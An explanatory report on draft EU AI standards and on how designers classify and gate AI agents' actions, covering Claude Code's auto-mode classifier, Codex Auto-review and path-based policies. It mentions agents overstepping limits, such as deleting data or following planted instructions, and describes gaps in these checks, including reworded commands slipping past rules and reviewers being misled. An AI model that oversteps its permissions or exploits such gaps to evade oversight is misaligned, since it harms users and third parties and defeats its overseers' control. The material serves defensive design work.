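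Public comment on several draft standards ended only recently. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, gives 11 November as the closing date for the risk management draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October for the human oversight draft.

Even with the later deadline for high-risk systems, vendors will have little time to apply the final logging standard. The catalogue entry for the draft gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. The quality management standard took about eleven weeks to get from its announcement to the *Official Journal*. At the same pace, the logging standard would appear there in mid-August 2027, less than four months before the duties for recruitment systems begin. Vendors can't sensibly wait that long to design their logs, so they will have to build from the draft and correct the differences later.

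CEN and CENELEC have shortened the process for six of the most delayed drafts. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they may skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry ends in a positive vote, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version. If an expert points out that a draft neglects tool calls, for example, the first edition could still have that gap.

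Outsiders also have trouble following work on the EU's AI standards. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more open. Openness matters because people who are not legislators write these standards, which turn vague legal terms into working requirements.

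### What the drafts would require

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the text of prEN 18228, follows the usual cycle of identifying hazards, estimating risks and reducing them. It also has the provider trace how a hazard leads to harm, by describing a risk scenario, the hazardous situation in which that scenario exposes somebody to the hazard, and the resulting harm. For the recruitment agent, the hazard might be its power to reject people. The scenario is a scanned CV with two pages missing, the hazardous situation is a ranking based on the remaining page, and the harm is that the applicant loses a chance of a job.

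Like the Act, the draft doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk, but it requires providers to set objective criteria for them. Providers need a written policy for setting these criteria and a file of the resulting records, which makes their judgement easier to inspect. An inspector can ask why the vendor accepted six wrongful rejections in 400 applications and compare the answer with what the vendor wrote before testing.

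The draft's definition of harm suits the recruitment agent better than the one in the ISO/IEC guide. It includes physical, psychological, societal or economic interference with fundamental rights, whether or not the person knows about it. An applicant who never learns that an agent rejected her can therefore count as harmed. Damage to data counts only if it can affect someone's health, safety or rights, so the draft, like Article 9, doesn't cover other data damage caused by the operations agent.

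The draft addresses some of the risks of agents, though it doesn't name them. According to Nannini and colleagues, the provider must consider a system's autonomy and how it adapts during operation when identifying the characteristics that create risk. A vendor therefore could not assess the recruitment agent as just a scoring program with access to email. But the draft's benchmark for safeguards is the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which need not include experimental research. Many safeguards for agents are so new that it is unclear which would qualify.

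CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, lists measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several types of attack. If a CV contains hidden instructions, for example, prevention could mean removing invisible text before the model reads the file, and detection could mean comparing the visible text with the extracted text. A vendor might also limit the damage by denying email access to the part of the system that reads CVs. The draft states that nobody can eliminate all such risks, and it allows alternative measures if the provider justifies them in the technical documentation.

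It covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards. That division is awkward for agents, because ordinary access control usually determines whether an agent may delete a folder, and a planted instruction does much less damage when the agent lacks that permission. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for tool-using systems has to address permissions in the system's architecture, and they look outside the model for the limits. This seems right, since an attacker who can mislead the model can also mislead it about its limits.

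Smith (2026), who also co-wrote the paper by Nannini and colleagues, explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical foundation for logging, while prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a set of common logging capabilities and an information model, for use with a risk management system.

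CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) makes the amount of logging depend on the possible harm. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must arrange for logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This could be well beyond the Act's six-month minimum, which would help an applicant who first suspects discrimination in the seventh month. The draft's examples of events include temperature readings, processor use and changes in accuracy, which suit a factory system better than an agent that sends emails. Its definition of an event is broad enough to include tool calls, but providers have to infer this themselves.

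The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) names three types of human oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. For example, a recruiter who checks yesterday's rejections is doing a retrospective review, while responding to a permission prompt probably counts as intervention after an alert. Other clauses cover the time available to react, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The last of these will be important for agents that complete dozens of actions before a person has read the first.

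It is doubtful that these standards will be enough for agents. The Future Society, a policy organisation whose report Nannini and colleagues cite, concluded that they "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". That conclusion predates the enquiry drafts, but the cybersecurity draft still has only one short clause on threats to generative models, compared with five subsections on data poisoning.

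### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute

Many companies hold or plan to get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) is the European edition. "EN" means that the European bodies have adopted the text, but only a listing in the *Official Journal* creates a presumption of conformity.

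The Commission's FAQ says that it requested a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives". By contrast, prEN 18228 concerns the people whom a system might harm, and expressly excludes the management of risks that organisations face.

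If the recruitment agent wrongly rejects older applicants, but few of them complain and the company still fills every post with capable people, the company may see little risk beyond an unlikely lawsuit. The harm to the applicants is the same whether or not anybody sues. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess effects on individuals and society, but the certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI. An auditor can issue it without deciding whether this particular agent is acceptable under Article 9. Certification may still save a vendor work, since the vendor can reuse the roles, training records and review procedures.

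### Guidance on agents and its legal force

Governments have published advice about agents faster than they have written binding rules. The most practical guidance is Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which was launched on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. It applies equally to companies that build agents and those that buy them.

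NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of any AI system. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Like the European draft, the framework leaves the organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. Because it predates the wide use of agents, it has no specific advice on tool permissions. In February 2026 NIST began its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative is a programme of work rather than a standard, so companies cannot comply with it.

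In the same month, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on agents and personal data. The guidance creates no new duties, but it shows how the AEPD, which can impose fines, interprets the General Data Protection Regulation. Ignoring it would therefore be riskier for a Spanish employer than ignoring IMDA's guidance is for a Singaporean company.

The European Commission has been slower to address agents. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 its AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on them, and that its help desk called its own thinking on the subject "only preliminary". The draft guidelines of May 2026 discuss agents that work together, but the purpose is to explain how to determine whether a system is high-risk, which doesn't help engineers choose which actions need approval.

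### Limits on permissions

All the guidance favours giving an agent no more access than its task needs, which security engineers call least privilege. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists the four steps in Singapore's framework, beginning with assessing risks and limiting agents' powers. IMDA recommends restricting the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach, and giving each agent its own identity. Under that advice, the operations agent would have its own account, with access to the test folders, instead of using the engineer's login.

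NIST's work approaches the same problem through identity and authorisation, the technical means by which a storage service recognises an agent and controls what it may do. The AEPD starts from data minimisation, the legal rule that an organisation may process only the personal data it needs, and therefore pays particular attention to an agent's memory. A recruitment agent with access only to the current applications might still have a record in its memory from last year that one candidate asked about sick leave, which a conventional list of permissions would not show.

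### Human checkpoints

IMDA gives the clearest advice on when an agent should stop for human approval. It recommends approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as permanently deleting data or making a payment, and for behaviour outside the agent's normal pattern. Under this advice, the operations agent could move files to a recoverable bin by itself but would need approval to empty it. The framework also recommends checking whether human oversight remains effective over time, since people who approve many requests tend to pay less attention.

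The AEPD is concerned with how an agent affects the people whose data it uses. Under data protection law, an email rejecting a job applicant may need meaningful human involvement even if the employer considers it routine. NIST's 2023 framework is more general. It recommends documented processes for human oversight and a way to switch off a system that doesn't perform as intended, but leaves the choice of checkpoints to the organisation.

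These approaches can give different answers for the same action. Emptying a bin of old test files is irreversible, so IMDA's criteria would call for approval, but data protection law would have little bearing unless the files held personal data. Changing an applicant's score is easy to reverse, but it may determine whether she gets an interview. A company that considers only reversibility would miss the second case.

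### Traceability

The texts all call for records that let someone reconstruct what an agent did, but for different purposes. In prEN 18229-1, traceability means that an authority or the provider can verify from the logs that the system worked like the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. IMDA and NIST put more weight on linking an agent's actions to an identity and to whoever authorised them. After a wrong deletion, the operations agent's owner would want to know whether the agent malfunctioned and who had told it to act on that folder.

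Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources for *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They argue that each consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions from end to end. Official advice on permissions and records therefore describes a goal that most companies have yet to reach.

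Data protection is also in tension with keeping detailed logs for a long time. The logging draft would have a provider plan to keep records until an irreversible harm comes to light, which could take years for a rejected applicant. Those records may contain CVs, scores and the agent's notes on thousands of other people, and data minimisation favours deleting them early. The draft has a clause on log protection and privacy, but a provider still has to choose what to keep. One reasonable compromise is to keep the sequence of actions, the software version and the approvals for longer, and to store the personal content separately with an earlier deletion date. An investigator who arrives after that date may be able to establish that the agent rejected someone, but not which line of the CV it misread.

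## How designers classify the risk of each action

The official guidance recommends human approval for an agent's most dangerous actions, but designers still need a way to identify them among the hundreds that one request can set off. They can greatly reduce this work by first removing every permission the task doesn't require, such as access to an email account, because they don't have to rate the risk of actions the agent can't take.

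### Permissions before classification

Least privilege works only if software applies it to each action. Surapani and colleagues combine it with another old security principle, complete mediation, which requires software to check every attempt to use a resource at the moment of use. For an agent, this check happens at each tool call, in a component called a policy enforcement point that sits between the agent and a resource such as a storage service. The component checks who made the original request, what task they delegated, and whether that task covers this operation on this target.

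Checking only the agent's login isn't enough. Suppose the operations agent has an administrator's account, and a trainee with no right to touch the payroll folders asks it to clear out old files. If the agent tries to delete a payroll folder, the storage service receives a valid login and carries out the command. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, an intermediary that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. To prevent this, the enforcement point has to trace the request back to the trainee, or the company has to give the agent an account no more powerful than the trainee's.

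The limit must also be enforced outside the model. An instruction such as "do not delete files" works only if the model follows it, because the agent's account can still delete them. The harness may have dropped the instruction while shortening the record of a long task, planted text may contradict it, or the model may not treat overwriting a file as deleting it. If the storage service refuses all deletions from the agent's account, the limit holds whether or not the model follows the instruction.

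Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, makes the same distinction between instructions, which influence what the model attempts, and permission rules, which the harness enforces. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar separation for banks. The model's prompt includes a written profile of the organisation, but the profile can't grant permissions. A separate record lists the tools and data a workflow may use and when the permission expires. The software refuses any tool call without this record and may pass only narrower versions of it to other components.

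According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's programming agent, Codex, relies on the computer's operating system for its sandbox. By default, Codex can write only to the current working folder and temporary folders, and it has no network access. Even in the working folder, the project's version history is read-only. The cloud version removes passwords and other secrets after set-up, before the agent starts work, so the agent can't leak them.

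Least privilege still leaves a good deal of risk, because an agent can misuse a permission it needs. The recruitment agent has to be able to send rejection emails, but it could send one to the wrong applicant. Designers therefore have to distinguish between the actions that the agent is technically able to take.

### Fixed rules

The simplest method checks a tool's name and arguments, such as a folder or web address, against a list. In Claude Code, users and administrators can write rules that deny an action, ask a person to approve it, or allow it. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. A broad deny rule therefore blocks an action even if a narrower rule allows it. For example, an administrator who denies all commands for a cloud service can't make an exception for listing its files. The fixed order is inconvenient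 in such cases, but it makes the rules easy to check.

When OpenAI uses Codex internally, it lets the agent view proposed code changes and read server logs without approval (OpenAI, 2026). It blocks a public text-sharing site and requires approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar web domain. Administrators can prevent users from overriding such limits.

Fixed rules are fast and predictable, and an agent's arguments can't change their results. But they match the wording of a command, and programmers can usually write the same command in several ways. For example, `git push` sends a programmer's changes to a shared copy of the project. A rule that blocks commands beginning with those words doesn't block `git -C . push`, which has the same effect. Anthropic therefore warns that these rules don't form a security boundary around a program, and recommends a sandbox when the limit has to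 hold.

Allow rules can also cover far more than the people who write them intend. For example, a rule that permits any command beginning with `python` lets the agent run any Python program it writes, including one that deletes files. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had written this rule.

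Some rules rely on labels supplied by a tool's publisher. Codex, for example, always requires approval for a call to an outside tool if the call is labelled destructive. This protects the user only if the label is correct.

A rule also can't weigh several facts against each other. It can match the word "test" in a folder's name, but it can't take into account that the folder is in shared storage and that somebody changed a file in it yesterday.

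### Scores

Scoring systems rate an action on several dimensions and combine the ratings. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, describe one in detail. A language model first identifies the relevant contexts, such as an untrusted website or an unverified user, and the relevant dimensions, such as privacy, consent and reversibility. It then scores the action from 0 to 1 on each dimension in each context, and a person can correct the scores. AURA combines them into a gamma score:

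γ = Σ u(d) × ( Σ p(c,d) × s(c,d) )

Here *s(c,d)* is the score for dimension *d* in context *c*. The inner sum averages one dimension's scores across contexts, using weights *p(c,d)* that add up to 1. The outer sum multiplies each average by the dimension's importance, *u(d)*, and adds the results. To make different actions comparable, AURA divides γ by the sum of the importance weights and multiplies by 100.

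Suppose the operations agent proposes to delete a test folder permanently. The assessor gives 1.0 for irreversibility, 0.2 for reach and 0.1 for doubt about the user's authorization. Data sensitivity scores 0.1 based on the folder's name and 0.5 based on its location in shared storage, so the average is 0.3 if both contexts count equally. With equal weights for the four dimensions, γ is 1.6 out of a possible 4, so the normalised score is 40 out of 100.

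Under the paper's sample thresholds, the system automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies protective measures to those between 30 and 60, and sends those above 60 to a person. The deletion would fall in the middle band, but if the assessor gave irreversibility five times the weight of each other dimension, the score would rise to 70 and the action would go to a person. Choosing the weights is therefore as much a judgement about acceptable risk as choosing the thresholds.

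An average can also hide one severe problem among several mild ones. AURA therefore calculates the variance of the scores and converts it into a concentration figure from 0 to 100. With equal weights, the deletion gets about 73, which would show an assessor that one dimension accounts for most of the risk. However, the sample thresholds use only the average, so a designer has to add a separate rule for concentrated risk.

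As an example, Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest giving 50% of the weight to general dimensions such as privacy and fairness, 40% to dimensions specific to the field, and 10% to dimensions specific to the action. Under that split, a danger specific to one action can raise its score by at most 10 points, which seems too little for deletions and payments.

In the paper's worked example, an agent wants to create an account on an untrusted website using someone's personal details. The action scores 58, with consent as the main concern, so the agent has to pause, confirm which email address to use and verify the person's identity. The paper contains no measurements of how well such scores predict harm. It is also inconsistent about actions with high scores, which are sent to a person under the sample thresholds but blocked under a list of standard measures.

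*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for software that runs many agents, calculates risk by multiplying the probability of harm, its impact, and the scope of the people or assets that the action affects. This is close to the definition of risk in the ISO/IEC guide. Reversibility and authority remain separate inputs to the final decision, so a low probability of harm can't cancel out an action's irreversibility. But the formula requires a probability for each action, and designers can't know how likely a folder called "test" is to contain live data without counting how often such folders do.

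### Inherited risk

A large company can't assess every possible action from scratch. An inheritance scheme assigns risk attributes to a domain, to the processes within it, and to the types of decision within each process. A new action inherits the attributes of its place in this hierarchy, and the scheme then adjusts them using live data.

For the recruitment agent, the domain is employment, which involves personal data and a risk of discrimination. The process is screening for one post, which adds a deadline and a known group of applicants. The decision type is a rejection, which affects somebody's livelihood and is hard to reverse. When a programmer adds a tool that sends rejections by text message, the new action inherits all these characteristics without a fresh assessment. Live data might include the number of people in a batch or the share of CVs the agent could not read properly.

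*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes a simpler version with four tiers, from least to most strict: "auto", "spot check", "gate" and "hold". Each domain has a default tier. A governing component then examines the evidence the agent has gathered in the case and may raise the tier but never lower it.

The one-way adjustment is a sensible precaution because it prevents an overeager agent or planted text from moving an action to a less strict class. However, a default that is too strict stays that way until somebody rewrites it. If a company classed its whole storage service as "gate", its staff would have to approve the removal of every temporary file.

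The hierarchy's usefulness also depends on how well its categories sort actions. An action can belong to two domains at once, as when the operations agent cleans up a folder of old CVs. A cautious designer would apply the stricter of the two inherited classes.

### Claude Code's auto mode

It is hard to tell from fixed rules, scores or inherited classes whether the user asked for an action. A model-based permission checker can compare the user's request with what the agent is about to do. Anthropic and OpenAI each released one for their programming agents in 2026.

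Anthropic's checker is part of a setting called auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made it the starting mode for most subscribers in August, and it has since extended this to its other plans. Explicit deny and ask rules still apply first. As Anthropic originally described the design, the remaining actions then fall into three tiers:

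1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading and searching files, run at once, and so do actions that the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block the action. This tier includes most shell commands, web requests, outside tools and the creation of subordinate agents.

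The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage, so checking them is quick and takes little compute. If the classifier decides to block, it examines the same material again, reasoning step by step. The second stage clears most of the harmless actions that the first stopped, but it also lets through a few dangerous ones.

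#### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations because an agent could write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and the classifier might then allow it. The harness also removes tool output because outsiders can plant instructions there. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a web address and the agent follows it, the classifier receives the agent's command, which the user never requested, but not the file.

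The classifier loses some useful information this way. If the agent cancels job number 123, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. When Anthropic's engineers tested a version that included the agent's messages and tool output, it did worse on a set of real overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

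By August 2026, Anthropic was giving the classifier some information about the environment. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives a list of files with unsaved changes.

#### How the classifier decides

Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what an action actually does. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script. If the agent joins several commands, the whole chain counts as one action.

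The current version applies its rules in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's configuration guide:

- A hard deny rule blocks the action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending private data to outside destinations.
- A soft deny rule blocks destructive or risky actions, such as overwriting a project's shared history, unless an exception or a clear request applies.
- An allow rule makes an exception to a soft deny rule.
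- Explicit user intent overrides any soft block that remains, but only if the user described the exact action.

A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history with a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Similarly, a request to delete old test files wouldn't cover permanently deleting a shared folder that the user never mentioned.

By default, the classifier treats everything as external except the working folder and the shared copies of the project that the user has already connected. A company has to mark its own storage and internal websites as trusted, or the classifier will treat them as places where data could leak.

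When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies the action if the check fails to produce a verdict.

### Codex Auto-review

With OpenAI's checker, Auto-review, any action that Codex's sandbox allows runs without review. If an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, for instance by using the network or writing to another folder, Codex has to request approval, and a separate reviewer agent decides in place of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer.

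According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer is separate because developers train the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run, and engineers can test and improve it independently.

The reviewer rates the action's risk as low, medium, high or critical. It also rates how clearly the user authorised the action. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026) lists the authorisation ratings as unknown, low, medium and high. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can run if the policy allows them. A high-risk action needs sufficient authorisation and must not match a deny rule. The reviewer denies critical actions even if the user clearly requested them. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

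The reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks. This helps it determine where job number 123 came from, but also exposes it to persuasive explanations and planted text. OpenAI's testers misled it into approving commands. Which design is better depends on whether missing context or hostile text is the greater danger in a particular task.

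The sandbox boundary matters as much as the reviewer. If an engineer adds the shared storage to the folders that Codex may write to, deletions there no longer cross the boundary, so they aren't reviewed. In Claude Code's original design, a shell command that deletes a folder goes to the classifier even if the folder is inside the project. OpenAI recommends adding only narrow folders, because each addition determines how every future action in that folder is classified.

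After a denial, Codex must either take a substantially safer route or ask the user. The agent's current turn stops after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees can approve one denied action for a single retry. The reviewer then examines it again, taking the approval into account, and may still refuse.

### From a class to a response

A risk class is useful only if it leads to a response, and most systems use some version of four responses: run the action, run it and log it for later attention, ask a person, or block it. Logging suits actions that somebody can reverse after noticing the mistake. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, for example, lets an uncertain but reversible action proceed with extra monitoring or a notice to the operator.

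*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses reversibility to decide how to handle an action when it is unclear whether the evidence supports it. The system monitors the action if somebody can undo it and refers it to a person if nobody can. It chooses the response by applying fixed rules to recorded values, without calling a language model, so the same record always leads to the same response and an auditor can repeat the decision later.

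Fatouros and colleagues propose a three-tier scheme for security teams at financial firms:

| Tier | Typical actions | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorting alerts, looking up known threats, summarising | Nothing |
| 2 | Medium-impact actions, reversible containment of an attack, drafting a notice to a regulator | An analyst countersigns |
| 3 | Actions that are severe, hard to reverse, legally binding or harmful to customers | A named person approves and records the reason |

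In one example, an agent examines an email that appears to impersonate a client and requests a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the severity as medium and its own confidence as 0.71. It recommends holding the payment and drafting a report to the regulator. Both steps are reversible, but the severity and limited confidence put the case in tier 2, so work stops until an analyst approves them. Adding a lesson to the agent's long-term memory also needs at least tier 2 approval, because a false entry could mislead the agent in many later cases.

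Requiring a named person and a written reason makes it clear who is responsible, but doesn't guarantee that the person reads the request carefully. A more serious weakness is that the main agent chooses the tier. If planted text misleads the agent about an action, the agent may also misjudge how much approval the action needs. Separate software could assign the tier based on the tool and its target, and let the agent raise the tier but not lower it. Fatouros and colleagues have not tested the scheme yet, but they plan to compare the agent's choices with tiers that people have assigned to a set of scenarios.

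Asking for approval also requires someone to be available. When Claude Code runs without a user interface and reaches its limit of blocked actions, it ends the process. The recruitment agent might work through applications overnight, so it would be more practical to queue actions for a recruiter to review in the morning.

### Six actions by the two agents

The table below rates six actions on four dimensions. The levels for reach and data sensitivity come from *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates whole agents but has scales that also suit single actions. The authorization levels come from Codex. The ratings and responses are examples, and a company could reasonably choose different ones.

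| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Data sensitivity | Authorization | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agent reads the CVs for this post | Changes nothing | One internal system | Regulated | High | Run |
| Recruitment agent changes an applicant's score | Easy to reverse | One internal system | Regulated | High | Run, log the old score, review daily |
| Recruitment agent emails 60 rejections | Irreversible | Outside the company | Regulated | High | Ask a person |
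| Operations agent moves a test folder to a recoverable bin | Reversible for 30 days | Several internal systems | Internal | Medium | Run and log |
| Operations agent permanently deletes the same folder | Irreversible | Several internal systems | Internal | Medium | Ask a person |
| Operations agent copies files to an address it found in a text file | Irreversible | Outside the company | Internal | Low | Block |

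The two actions on the test folder differ only in reversibility, but that is enough to change the response.

Data sensitivity has limited influence on how designers classify an action. All three of the recruitment agent's actions involve regulated data, so requiring approval for all such actions would stop the agent at every CV. Sensitivity matters more when an action changes the data or sends it outside the company.

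Both commercial checkers might let the rejection emails through, because they give weight to the user's wishes and the employer has clearly authorised the emails. That makes sense when a programmer risks her own files, but here the risk falls on the applicants, who haven't authorised anything. To protect them, a vendor would need a rule that the employer's instruction can't override, such as mandatory approval before any rejection. In Claude Code, an ask rule would have this effect, because the harness applies it before the classifier.

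The table also treats each action separately, although acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable task.

### One command in several classes

The command `rm -r test-data` deletes a folder called "test-data" and everything in it. Its wording is the same in all of these situations, but its class should differ:

- The agent created the folder ten minutes ago for its own temporary files. The command can run.
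- The folder is part of a programming project, and version control holds a copy of every file. The command can run, with a log entry.
- The folder is in the same project, but it contains a day of unsaved work. The agent should ask.
- The folder is in storage that several teams share, and the user asked only for more free space. The agent should ask, and name the folder in the question.
- The user never asked for a deletion, and the agent proposes one after reading a web page that recommends it. The permission checker should block the command.

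A rule that matches the text of the command would treat all five alike. To tell them apart, a checker needs information about who owns the folder, whether a copy exists and what the user said. The last two are fairly easy to obtain, but ownership is harder because the name on a shared folder may belong to someone who left the company years ago.

The risk of `git push` also depends on its destination. A command that routinely sends code to the team's private project would leak that code if it sent it to a public one. Claude Code now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before it runs the command.

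Circumstances can also change after the decision. An engineer might approve deleting a folder that holds only old files, and a colleague might then save a new dataset there. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* locks an action's tier once the governing component has set it, which prevents tampering but also stops the tier from reflecting new facts. Under *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, a change to any recorded input cancels the permission and triggers a new decision. Just before acting, the software that carries out the action also checks that the permission is still current. This protects the dataset only if the system records changes to the folder as an input, so the designer has to decide in advance which facts could make an approval out of date.

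## Why the risk of a task differs from the risk of its steps

Suppose a recruitment agent has permission to read CVs and to send email outside the company. It needs both permissions, and neither action is alarming on its own. But if the agent reads one applicant's CV and then emails the contents to another applicant, it has leaked personal data. A checker that examines only the reading step, or only the email's recipient, would find nothing wrong. The harm depends on the agent's path, meaning the ordered sequence of actions it has taken so far in a task.

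This can happen without an attacker. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital agent that brings forward several discharges, each for good reasons, which together break a rule on how long patients must stay under observation. Similarly, if the operations agent's recoverable bin has a size limit and erases its oldest files when full, the agent can reverse each move when it makes it, but enough moves cause a permanent loss.

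### Policies that take the path into account

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a framework they call "Policies on Paths". They define a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

*A* is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner. *P* is the path so far, with the type, input and output of each step. *s\** is the proposed action, and *Σ* is the state of the organisation, such as which other agents have opened confidential files. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result.

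Ordinary access control is a special case of this definition that ignores the path, the action's input and the state of the organisation. It returns 0 if the tool is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. A written instruction to the model doesn't fit the definition, because it makes bad paths less likely without evaluating them.

One of the paper's example policies aims to prevent data leaks. Each data source has a sensitivity level, and the software records the highest level the agent has accessed. When the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the policy scores the action by dividing that level by the maximum on the scale. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4. If the recruitment agent has read only the public job advert, at level 0, its email scores 0. If it has also opened a CV at level 3, the same email scores 0.75, whereas a list of permitted tools would treat the email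 the same way in both cases.

In this example, the recruitment agent has to read CVs before it can reject anyone, so every legitimate rejection would also score 0.75. Under the policy, the score depends on what the agent has read, but not on what it is about to send. The employer would need an exception, perhaps for emails that follow a fixed template and contain no text from a CV.

Another example policy blocks an external action by a high-risk agent unless the path contains a human approval. Taken literally, this policy would let one approval at the start of the task permit every later email. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by tying each confirmation to one exact proposal, which the agent can use only once.

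Enforcing some policies also requires information about the state of the whole organisation. In a bank, for example, an advisory agent that has seen details of a confidential deal might delegate a question to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but the exchange can breach the information barrier between the two departments. Only software that records both agents' activity can detect this.

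#### What the framework costs

Software can check an agent's sequence of actions quickly by keeping a short summary, such as the highest sensitivity level, the number of steps and whether anyone has given approval, and updating it after each action.

Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that an action violates at least one policy by multiplying the chances that it complies with each policy and subtracting the result from 1. If ten policies each return a violation probability of 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. The action might then be blocked even though its score under each policy is low. The formula also assumes that the policies are independent, which they often aren't. For example, an email that violates one rule about personal data is more likely to violate another.

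A more basic problem is that the scores may not be accurate probabilities. In the software that Kaptein and colleagues describe, a score of 0.7 indicates how serious a concern is, and nobody has shown that 70% of actions with that score are violations. Checking that would require many recorded paths on which people have marked the real violations, and not enough of these records exist yet. The paper contains no experiments. If the software stops working, the company must also either halt all its agents or let them run unchecked. And if an agent writes a script and runs it as one step, the policy can't evaluate what happens inside the script.

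### Tests of rules that use history

Other researchers have tested systems of this kind. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls them history-based checks, to distinguish them from checks on a single call.

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Google in which a language model writes a new policy for each task. The model reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text planted in a web page can't influence the initial policy. If the user asked the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy would require the agent to list the transactions first. The agent could then pay only a sender on that list, and only the amount received. A policy that only listed permitted tools would let the agent pay any amount to any account.

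The researchers assumed that an attacker had full control of the agent, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of actions that achieved the attacker's goal. On long tasks, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, compared with 32.4% for a list of permitted tools written for each task. With Sapien, the agent completed tasks at a rate within 4% of an unrestricted agent's, but took an average of 679 seconds per task instead of 548. Most of the remaining attacks depended on meaning, so a rule about the order of actions can't prevent them. For example, an attacker could change a rejection to a "strong hire" in a summary that the agent was supposed to write.

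In LeanGuard, people review the rules in advance, and software proves that the checker applies them correctly. For example, a rule can require an agent to read an order before changing it. In one set of customer service tests, agents without LeanGuard made at least 33 tool calls that broke the rules, and agents with it made none. Task success fell only from 72.7% to 70.9% when the agents received an explanation of each refusal.

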